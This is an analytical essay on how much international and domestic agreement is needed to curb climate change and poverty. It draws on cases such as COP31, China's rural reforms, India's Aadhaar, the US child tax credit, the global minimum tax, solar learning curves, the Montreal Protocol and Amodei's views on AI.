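In surveys, most people say they are willing to pay. In the survey that UNDP quotes, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would do so. They found that 69% of people were willing, but that people expected only 43% of others to be.

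The gap between those two figures is an assurance problem. For example, a town of 100 people might include 69 who would pay as long as at least half of the others did. If they expect only 43 people to pay, none of the 69 will, and the lack of payments will seem to prove them right. A reliable count of who is willing would be enough to get them to pay, though it would not persuade a free-rider. Brookings' *3 proposals to advance human development* calls correcting such mistaken expectations one of the most effective ways to encourage cooperation.

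How effective it would be depends on how many people are actually waiting for others to act. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments on public opinion in ten countries with large emissions. Support for ambitious policy rose when a foreign government pledged to act unconditionally, but not when it pledged to act only if others did. In most countries, people favoured making part of their own country's pledge conditional only when the unconditional part already met or exceeded the average needed to prevent dangerous warming.

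Aklin and colleagues conclude that the public wants climate action whether or not others act. If so, telling people the true figure would change fewer minds than the 26-point gap suggests. But participants in these experiments responded to firm promises from other countries, so at least some were conditional cooperators.

### The United States leaves

US withdrawals from climate agreements have tested the prediction about pivotal defectors more than once since the country rejected Kyoto. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. It had left by November 2020, and it rejoined under Biden a few months later. Trump announced a second exit in January 2025. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), this took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is due to leave the underlying UN convention in 2027. It has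 also stopped sending delegations to UN climate talks. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that 197 nations attended the November 2026 summit without it.

No mass withdrawal has followed the American one. Argentina looked most likely to leave next after its president, Javier Milei, called its negotiators home from the 2024 summit, but it filed a new climate pledge in November 2026. The pledge came two years late, and *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) reported that it loosened the country's limit on emissions. By then, almost 90% of the environmental commitments Argentina had joined were suspended or had lapsed, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *Política climática*. A government can retreat from climate action without formally withdrawing, which a count of withdrawals would miss.

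Outside the United States, large emitters show little sign of having given up. In *2025*, Sadasivam (2025) described a world, led by China, that raced to build renewable energy while the United States isolated itself. In June 2026, China's environment minister told other governments that the process would not "even slow down" because some countries were absent (*Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says*, AsiaOne, 2026). China makes most of the world's solar panels, so it has its own reasons to want the process to continue. Emissions across the G20, the group of the largest economies, slowed in 2025, and *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) notes that the UN's annual report names the United States as the major exception.

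This is good evidence against the claim that others copy a pivotal defector, but poor evidence against free-riding in general, because the countries in the ten-country example wouldn't copy one either. If one of them left the treaty, the other nine would each go from ten units to nine. Other governments may also expect the United States to come back. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and John Kerry, Biden's former climate envoy, told Gelles and Friedman that he thought other countries would welcome the United States back. If most governments expect its absence to last only a few years, they have less reason to change their plans.

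### The collapse in Antalya

COP31, the summit in Antalya, Turkey, that the United States missed, went badly. Turkey and Australia, which jointly presided, proposed an "Antalya pact" that contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or to more money for poorer countries. The EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

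*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, blames the EU for the pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries would have accepted the pact even though they thought it weak on finance.

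Neither account fits free-riding very well. The delegates disagreed in the open about what the deal should contain: who would have to give up fossil fuels, and who would pay for poorer countries to adapt. They also left a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation undecided. (Rich countries may well free-ride on one another when the time comes to pay.)

The need for consensus has made things worse because it gives each of the 197 countries a veto. They mostly negotiate in blocs, but a single bloc can still stop a decision.

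Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reported that delegates did agree on 36 items, though Carbon Brief calls several of the outcomes limited or procedural. About 80 countries also signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. They did so outside the formal talks, where no country could veto it.

Antalya also exposed a difficulty with Nordhaus's club, which is that a penalty meant to stop free-riding can become part of the fight over who pays. The EU already charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, such as steel and cement, if the producer has not paid a similar price at home. The charge is milder than a tariff on everything from outside the club but works on a similar principle. Chatterjee and Kung list it among the trade measures that developing countries objected to.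 Officials in Brussels can call it protection against free-riding, while a steel exporter in India sees a bill from a much richer customer.

### Keeping promises and making bigger ones

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

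The most recent figures cover only carbon dioxide. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% this year to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the war in Iran disrupted oil supplies. It expects emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use to rise, which would take the total from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Fossil emissions are projected to fall by 0.9% in China, 1.5% in the EU and 1.3% in the United States, and to rise by 4.4% in India. The United States left the Paris Agreement, but its emissions are projected to fall almost as fast this year as those of the EU, which stayed. The American fall mostly reverses a jump in coal use the year before, so it is weak evidence about the effect of policy in either direction.

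Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. The 2.6°C figure is 0.3°C higher than a comparable estimate from last year, and Harlan reports that the American decision to abandon its pledge has raised the odds of greater warming. Governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but UNEP now considers at least a temporary rise above 1.5°C unavoidable.

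To bring warming back down to 1.5°C by the end of the century, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The new pledges, from about two thirds of countries, would cut them by 11 to 15%. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the shortfall in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes.

Perfect enforcement of every pledge would therefore avoid only about 0.2°C of warming. The larger problem is that governments promise too little, and both theories can explain that. A government may promise little because most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to other countries, or because people in its coal regions would vote it out.

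If climate change is a fight over who pays, a society can act without waiting for others. Germany decided in 2020 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest, and promised up to €40 billion to the regions that would lose their mines and power stations. This was still coordination in the broad sense, because the country had to agree on who would pay and then compensate those regions. But the national parliament made the decision, and no foreign government could veto it.

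## How have societies reduced poverty and inequality?

Governments make most of their decisions about poverty without needing other countries' consent. A parliament can raise child benefit, for example, or a ruling party can let farmers sell their own grain. Societies that reduced poverty or inequality did so with very different amounts of agreement, so their experience gives some idea of how much agreement is needed.

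The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, were extremely poor in 2024, and expects the share to be 9.8% in 2026. The share was about 60% in 1950, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The early figures are rough because few countries surveyed household spending then. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty* says these early estimates depend on strong assumptions about how much of each country's growth reached poor people.

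Most of the recent fall in extreme poverty happened in China and India, and progress looks much more modest without them. China had about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015. India's decline began about a decade after China's.

The global rate of extreme poverty has hardly moved since 2019. Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), citing the World Bank's latest study, reports that another 243 million people would have escaped extreme poverty if the pace of 2000–13 had continued. In sub-Saharan Africa 43% of people are still below the line, compared with fewer than 2% in South Asia. But according to Our World in Data, more than 80% of South Asians live on $3 to $10 a day, so most of those who escaped are still poor by ordinary standards.

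### China

In 1978, eighteen farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided the collective's land among their households. Each family would deliver its share of the state's quota and keep the rest. This was illegal, so they promised to bring up the children of anyone who went to prison. The provincial party leader tolerated such arrangements, harvests rose, and by 1984 the national leadership had extended household farming to nearly every village. Grain output grew by about a third in those six years. The economist Justin Lin (1992) credited household farming with roughly half of the growth in farm output over the period. Factories, exports and migration to the cities then raised incomes for decades.

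The farmers of Xiaogang had to trust one another and the party's leaders had to settle a long argument among themselves, but nobody had to win an election or get a bill through a second chamber. The same system had also made it easy to force farmers into communes in the late 1950s. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain that it wrongly thought the villages could spare, and tens of millions of people starved.

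From 2013 China's government ran a campaign to help people who were still poor despite the country's growth. Officials went from household to household and registered about 90 million poor people. The party sent some three million officials to work in poor villages, and the state moved more than nine million people from remote areas into new housing. In 2021 Xi Jinping declared that China had ended extreme poverty. By the World Bank's measure, nearly all of the fall had happened by 2015, although China's own count, which uses a different poverty line, still included about 56 million rural poor people that year. The campaign required a great deal of state capacity, but most of the fall in poverty came from growth before the campaign began.

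### India

India's digital system began with Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number that the government links to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. In 2009, the government set up the agency that issues the numbers without passing a law. It sought a law in 2016 but lacked a majority in the upper house, so it presented the measure as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block. The Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare in 2018 but stopped private companies from demanding it.

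More than a billion people in India now have an identity number. The government also helped hundreds of millions of people open bank accounts so that it could pay pensions and wages directly, and a payment network launched in 2016 lets people send money between banks by phone. Direct payment can help poor people a lot. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2016) studied an earlier biometric card in Andhra Pradesh, which the state introduced first in randomly chosen areas. Workers on a public jobs scheme got their wages faster, and less of the money was lost before it reached them.

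The same economists found a much worse result in Jharkhand, where the state began requiring a fingerprint check before people could collect subsidised food. The check alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost 10% of their benefits on average. When the state later used the recorded transactions to decide how much grain to send to each shop, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount legitimate recipients received. In 2017 an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand died after officials had cancelled her family's unlinked ration card. Her mother said the girl had starved, but the government blamed malaria.

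A government with a capable administration could build the Aadhaar system without much public agreement, but the people the system excluded had little power to get it corrected. Aadhaar also can't explain much of India's long fall in poverty, which started about ten years before anyone had an Aadhaar number.

### The American child tax credit

In March 2021 the US Congress raised the child tax credit from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six. It also extended the full credit to the poorest families, who had received only part of it because they earned too little. No Republican voted for the law, which passed the Senate by 50 votes to 49.

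The expanded Child Tax Credit contributed to a fall in U.S. child poverty from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, according to the Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). These figures use the supplemental poverty measure, which counts tax credits and food aid as income and subtracts taxes and medical costs. The expansion lapsed at the end of 2021, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022, according to the Prince George Citizen's *Child poverty in the US jumped and income declined in 2022*. These are the rates as first published, before American statisticians corrected coding errors in the 2019 to 2024 poverty thresholds in July 2026.

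The expanded child tax credit was not the only reason child poverty was low in 2021. Burns and Fox (2022), in *The Impact of the 2021 Expanded Child Tax Credit on Child Poverty*, calculated that the credit lifted 2.9 million children out of poverty, about 4% of all American children, a figure that includes the effect of the older, smaller credit. Child Trends' *5 million more children experienced poverty in 2022 than in 2021* also credits stimulus payments, unemployment insurance and food aid, much of which ended too. Statista gives a rate of 12.6% for 2019, so child poverty roughly returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2022.

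The trend in child poverty looks different depending on the measure. The official measure ignores tax credits, and on that measure child poverty fell by only 0.7 percentage points in 2021. It reached a record low in 2025, while the supplemental measure's record low is still 2021, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021*. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *New Child Poverty Data Reinforce the Powerful Impact of Economic Policies* puts the supplemental rate for 2025 at nearly three times that low. Politicians can therefore choose the measure that suits their argument, which makes it harder to take the first step of noticing the problem.

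President Biden asked Congress to extend the larger child tax credit, but Congress let it expire, as ITEP, a tax research group, recounts. Democrats held half the Senate's seats and needed every one of their votes. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, objected to the cost and wanted a work requirement. All fifty Republicans also opposed the bill, so it lacked a majority, though people often describe its failure as one man's veto. The tax agency had shown that it could send monthly payments to the families of some 60 million children, and the senators understood what the money did, but they disagreed about who should get it.

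### Does democracy help the poor?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that democracy should help the poor because elected leaders try to prevent famines that voters would punish them for, and because a free press alerts the government when people in a distant province are starving. Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, tested the wider claim that democracy improves poor people's lives. He used death rates among infants and young children, which are highest in poor families and easier to compare between countries than poverty rates.

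In 44 countries that became democracies between 1970 and 1999, infant mortality fell by 10.7% in the five years before the change and by 7.4% in the five years after. Earlier studies had found that democracies did better, but Ross thought missing data had biased their results. Poor dictatorships that borrow from the International Monetary Fund have to publish statistics, whereas successful ones such as Cuba or Saudi Arabia can withhold them and so drop out of the sample. Between 1970 and 2000, child mortality fell by 47% in the 26 authoritarian states with the least data, compared with 39% in the other 54.

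Ross estimated the missing figures, compared each country with its own past and allowed for the worldwide spread of cheap treatments. In 15 tests with different sets of data, democracy had a statistically significant effect once, which is about what chance would produce. Even in that test, a move from complete dictatorship to complete democracy would have reduced child mortality by only 0.2 deaths per thousand a year, equal to about five weeks of the general decline of 2 per thousand a year.

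Democracies spend more on health and education than non-democracies. Ross suggested that much of this money pays for services that better-off families used to buy privately. If a new public clinic mainly treats children whose parents once paid a private doctor, public spending rises but few additional children get treatment.

Later researchers have disagreed with Ross. Martel García reworked Ross's study in *Democracy is good for the poor* (2014) and reached the conclusion in the title. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) compared African siblings born to the same mother before and after their country became democratic, and found that infant deaths fell by about 12% of their average rate. PoliSciData summarises another study of African families, which found that democracy narrowed the gap in infant deaths between more and less vulnerable groups, probably because governments provided more basic services.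 Comparing siblings removes many of the differences between countries that troubled Ross, though the results may not apply outside Africa.

Ross also held income per person constant, so his tests would largely miss any lives that democracy saved by making a country richer. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, 2019) estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run. *Does Democracy Cause Growth?* (Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni) reviewed 188 studies and also found a positive effect. Democracy has therefore probably helped poor people in many countries, but China's record shows that poverty can fall enormously without it.

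### Why don't voters take more from the rich?

Poverty and inequality can move in opposite directions. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. In China, it rose from about 0.3 in the early 1980s to 0.49 in 2008, according to official figures, while hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. The coefficient has since fallen a little. In the United States, by one widely used estimate, the top 1% receive about a fifth of all pre-tax income, roughly twice their share in 1980. Other economists find a much smaller rise. Inequality among all the world's people has fallen since the 1990s, mainly because incomes in China and India grew faster than those in rich countries.

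In a democracy, the poorer half of the voters could in principle vote themselves some of the richer half's money. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard turned this idea into a model in 1981. Everyone pays the same share t of their income in tax, and the government divides the proceeds equally. Each voter then gains

t × (mean income − own income)

Suppose mean income is 60,000 and the median voter, who has as many people earning more as earning less, earns 45,000. A 10% tax whose revenue is divided equally costs this voter 4,500 and returns 6,000, a gain of 1,500. A few very high incomes pull the mean above the median, so most voters gain and the tax passes.

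By this arithmetic alone, the median voter should want a tax of 100%, which would leave them 15,000 better off. But in the model people work less as taxes rise, which limits the tax the voter wants. If everyone earned 2.5% less for each ten percentage points of tax, the median voter's best rate would be 50%, for a gain of about 940. If the drop were 3.4%, the voter would want no tax.

The model also predicts that more unequal countries will redistribute more. If the mean income rose to 70,000 and the median stayed the same, the 10% tax would be worth 2,500 to the median voter. But Sweden redistributes far more than the United States, although its incomes before tax are no more unequal. The historian Peter Lindert called this pattern the Robin Hood paradox.

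Several things probably limit redistribution. Poorer people vote less, so the voter who decides the election may earn 55,000 and gain only 500. Governments also spend much of their revenue on things like universities and pensions, which serve the middle class well, instead of handing it out equally. Voters choose between parties rather than tax rates, and someone who would gain from a higher tax may care more about religion or immigration. The very rich can threaten to move their money abroad. None of this requires a failure to cooperate, except perhaps when governments undercut one another's taxes.

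Acemoglu and three colleagues (2015) compared countries before and after they became democratic. Tax revenue rose as a share of the economy, but inequality did not consistently fall. They later summarised this in VoxEU's *Democracy causes economic development* as no effect on inequality. But the 2015 study also found that inequality tended to rise after democratisation where a few families had owned most of the land. One possible reason is that landowners who lose control of a government can still buy influence over the next one.

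Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied whether average citizens influence policy in the United States. They checked which of 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 the government adopted. Once they controlled for the views of affluent Americans and of interest groups, the average citizen's views seemed to make almost no difference. Many newspapers covered the study by reporting that the country was an oligarchy.

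Critics pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans had agreed on about 90% of the proposals, and when both groups want the same thing, it is very hard to tell which one the government listened to. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that, on the 185 proposals where the groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, an advantage too small to amount to oligarchy. However, "affluent" here meant people richer than 90% of the population, such as a well-paid dentist, so we can learn little from the study about billionaires. It also leaves out any proposal so unwelcome to the wealthy that no pollster thought to ask about it.

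### Does it take a catastrophe?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that only four things have ever greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole societies, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. Japan's richest 1% received about 20% of all income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, landowners had to pay the surviving workers much more. If Scheidel is right, agreement has had little to do with large reductions in inequality, and another one might require a similar catastrophe.

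Sweden is a difficult case for this theory because it fought in neither world war, yet the income share of its top 1% fell from over 20% early in the twentieth century to about 5% by 1980. Scheidel replies that the wars led even neutral Sweden to mobilise and raise taxes. Brazil and most of its neighbours reduced inequality in the 2000s with more schooling, higher minimum wages and cash payments to poor families, but the declines were much smaller than Japan's and later stalled. The economist Daniel Waldenström (2024) argues that wealth in Western countries became more equal mainly because ordinary families acquired houses and pensions, and much less because wars destroyed fortunes.

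Scheidel's theory is well supported for the largest and fastest reductions in inequality. It is hard to test as a claim about all reductions that matter, because a historian who looks for a threat of war or revolution can find one behind nearly any peaceful reform.

### A tax that needed other countries

A government that taxes company profits has to consider other countries' tax rates, because a multinational can record its profits wherever the rate is lowest. Oxfam described this as a prisoner's dilemma, and governments tried to escape it in 2021 with a 15% minimum tax. The tax covers multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million, wherever they operate.

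Suppose a German company records €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, some government can now collect another €10 million. The haven can collect it first, through a top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany can, under the agreement's income inclusion rule. If Germany had not adopted that rule, other countries where the company does business could collect the money under the undertaxed profits rule. The haven's low rate therefore no longer saves the company anything. Because another government will get the €10 million if the haven doesn't collect it, the haven has a reason to do so even if no one fines it for free-riding.

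Havens have responded much as this design would suggest. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, and Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). The model in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) had predicted that havens would lose revenue and other countries would gain. That could still happen if companies take longer to move their profits.

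The United States nearly wrecked the agreement. Trump withdrew the country from it in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-up taxes, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* describes. A year later, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the talks accepted a compromise. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs the negotiations, calls it a "side by side" arrangement in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. American multinationals no longer face the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule, though they still owe any local top-up tax. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* notes that the United States is the only country with this status so far, and that governments will review the arrangement by 2029.

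The exemption weakens the design's protection against free-riding. If an American company records its €100 million in the haven, the haven can still collect the €10 million, but if it doesn't, those two rules no longer let another country do so. America's own minimum tax may recover some of the money. A haven that mostly hosts American companies has less reason to raise its rate than it had in 2025.

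More than 60 countries and territories apply the global minimum tax, as Leigh Thomas of Reuters reported in July 2026. It raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue. *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD study, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. The larger ones paid higher tax rates and did not measurably cut investment or jobs. The OECD (2026) also estimates that the tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45%, but that figure comes from a model, not observed behaviour.

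Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, replies that first-year revenue was about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023, and that one year is too short to see investment fall. Michel, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, also argues that the negotiation was probably unnecessary. The largest tax increases fell on companies whose home countries had adopted the income inclusion rule, which any country could have passed alone, as the United States did with its own version in 2017.

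This is a good objection to the claim that only a global deal could have worked. But a small country that acts alone in taxing its multinationals' foreign profits gives them a reason to move their headquarters. That risk would worry the Irish government more than it worries the US government. Bermuda would also probably have had little reason to start taxing profits if no other country had been ready to tax them instead.

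Countries still disagree over how to share the revenue. A UN proposal would do more to curb profit shifting, but according to the Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026), the EU and the UK are resisting it although they would gain from it. Tax havens may also start to compete through subsidies, since the January package treats some tax breaks for payroll, equipment and production more favourably. The extra revenue reduces inequality only when governments spend it on people who have less.

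### How many people had to agree?

Only the minimum tax needed agreement across many governments, and self-interest was much of the reason they agreed. Tax havens would have lost money by refusing, and the United States got an exemption. China's reforms and most of India's digital system needed a capable government and the consent of relatively few people. The child tax credit depended on a conflict, which its supporters won by a single vote in March 2021 and lost by a similarly small margin in December, although American officials were equally able to pay the credit in both months.

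Poverty has therefore fallen a long way without anything like a national consensus. China is a counterexample to the strict claim that a society must be good at reaching broad agreement before it can reduce poverty. Agreement among only a few people was risky, though, because they could be badly wrong, and the families who lost their rations in Jharkhand had no easy way to correct them.

The claim is more convincing for the people who are still extremely poor. According to a World Bank study reported by Crónica Viva, 87% of them will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places with conflict and fragile government, or in both by 2030. Many of their governments cannot reliably collect taxes or keep roads open, so a joint decision to help the poor may never be carried out beyond the capital. Peace and a working administration would probably help them more than wider agreement about what to do.

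## Can technology, including AI, replace coordination?

An invention can change what each country gains by acting alone, so that less depends on agreement. In the ten-country climate example, each country cut one unit on its own, but ten units each would have been best for the group. If a new technology lowers the cost of every unit by 3, each country cuts four units without a treaty, and the best joint amount rises to thirteen units each. Each country then cuts four times as much as before, but still nine units less than the countries would choose together.

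That shortfall may not matter. If ten units each are enough to keep the climate safe, a technology that cuts the cost of every unit by 9 would get all ten countries to that level without a treaty. People who expect technology to replace coordination are relying on something like this.

### Solar power

Solar panels are the best evidence for that bet. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. The percentage is called the learning rate:

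price after n doublings = starting price × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

At a learning rate of 20%, a panel that costs $1.00 per watt will cost 80 cents after one doubling of cumulative production, 64 cents after two and 11 cents after ten.

Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that solar panels cost $106 per watt in 1976, when the world had 0.3 megawatts of them, and 38 cents per watt in 2019, when it had about 579,000 megawatts. Capacity had doubled almost 21 times. Studies of solar power find that the price falls by an average of about 20% with each doubling, which would have brought it down to roughly $1. The actual fall works out at about 24% per doubling.

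Falling prices also make people buy more, so the curve alone doesn't prove that buying panels made them cheaper. Our World in Data cites a study of American weapons production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the war rather than on price. Costs fell faster as production grew, and the decline slowed again once the war ended. This suggests that buying the early, expensive units does make later ones cheaper.

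The early buyers of solar panels were mostly governments and people whom governments subsidised. The United States put panels on satellites from 1958 and paid for research and bulk purchases in the 1970s. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the market price, and added the cost to electricity bills. By 2017 the surcharge for all renewables was 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year for a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Chinese state banks and local governments helped manufacturers build enormous factories. Q-Cells, a German company that was once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

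This required a majority in the German parliament and voters who put up with the surcharge for two decades, but no treaty. German households paid for a benefit that went mostly to people outside Germany, which is roughly the opposite of free-riding, although many supporters of the law also hoped that German firms would dominate the industry.

Countries now need much less persuading to buy solar panels. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts the average cost of electricity at $44 per megawatt-hour for new solar farms and $33 for onshore wind, counting construction and running costs over a project's life. More than 90% of new large renewable projects generate electricity for less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. In sunny regions, round-the-clock power from solar panels with batteries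 costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026), compared with $70 to $85 for new coal in China.

The world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar in 2025, and IRENA reports that close to two thirds of it was in China. Costs are now falling more slowly, partly because each doubling of total capacity takes more panels than the last. With about 2,400 gigawatts installed, the next doubling would take nearly five years at the 2025 pace.

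Much of the remaining cost of solar power comes from things other than the panels. The cost of American solar power rose from $59 to $70 per megawatt-hour in 2024, which PV Tech's *IRENA* attributes to slow permits, queues for grid connections and the cost of other equipment. In many countries, Dardour and colleagues report, the main constraint is the cost of borrowing. For a solar farm that costs $700 per kilowatt to build and produces 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt for 25 years, repaying the loan adds about $30 to the cost of each megawatt-hour if the owners borrow at 4%, and about $60 if they borrow at 12%. Lenders charge more where they fear that the state will change the rules or that the utility won't pay its bills, so a government that cannot keep its promises may pay twice as much for power from the same panels.

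Cheap solar also does less to close old coal plants than to stop new ones from being built. The owner of an existing plant has already paid to build it and will keep running it as long as electricity sells for more than the fuel and upkeep cost. Closing it early leads to a fight over who pays, as it did in Germany's coal regions.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Spray cans were easy to change, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978, but refrigerators were harder to change. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

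Substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators were mostly not yet available when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont, which made CFCs, had less to lose from the protocol than an oil company does from a climate treaty, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements.

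The American government also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer far in the future. Even if the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost.

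Other governments cared less about skin cancer and more about cheap refrigerators. To bring them in, the treaty required members to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later also refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. Scott Barrett, the economist who studied why large climate treaties tend to collapse, argued that these trade restrictions made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined.

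Suppose there are ten identical countries, and giving up CFCs costs each of them 3 units more than it gains from its own cuts. Countries that join a treaty to give up CFCs don't trade with those that stay out, and each lost trading partner costs a country 1 unit. A country gets the same protection from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so that protection doesn't affect its decision.

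| Other countries that have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −9 | −3 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 |
| 9 | −3 | −9 |

With the trade restrictions, a country neither gains nor loses by joining when six others are members, and it gains when seven or more are. Without them, joining would leave it worse off by 3 however many others had joined, so no country would join. The restrictions therefore turn a free-rider problem into an assurance problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. The real treaty provided that assurance by taking effect only after at least 11 governments, representing two thirds of the world's use, had ratified it.

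A better substitute makes the turning point easier to reach. If it cuts the cost of joining from 3 to 1, joining breaks even once there are five other members. But without the trade rule, joining would still be a loss in this example, so the substitute would achieve nothing.

Poorer countries also wanted money. In 1990 governments set up a fund of $160 million to help them switch, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

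Someone also had to detect violations. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public and the Chinese government cracked down. Many of the replacement gases were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to negotiate another agreement in 2016 to phase them down.

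### Amodei's hopes and doubts

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made an influential version of the argument for AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields. He guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. On climate change, he expected AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat until cutting emissions was cheap enough to make "many of the objections moot".

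Some of his examples would directly reduce the need for coordination. A malaria vaccine that worked after one dose would be much easier to distribute than a treatment that people need every time they fall ill. A gene drive spreads a chosen gene through a wild population, and one or a few releases could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A country could release a gene drive without its neighbours' help, but mosquitoes cross borders, so it would also be deciding for those neighbours, who would have good reason to want a say.

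Amodei also observed that people tend to adopt health and consumer technologies when they can choose individually, while the technologies that get held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Mobile phones spread through Africa without much help from governments, but a power line across three provinces will probably always need that help.

He was less confident about inequality and economic growth than about invention. His list of what limits intelligence includes "constraints from humans", such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, and he thought corruption and weak institutions would make development harder. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level today. Half of that growth would come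 from better economic decisions made with AI, so finance ministers would have to accept its advice even when they profit from bad decisions.

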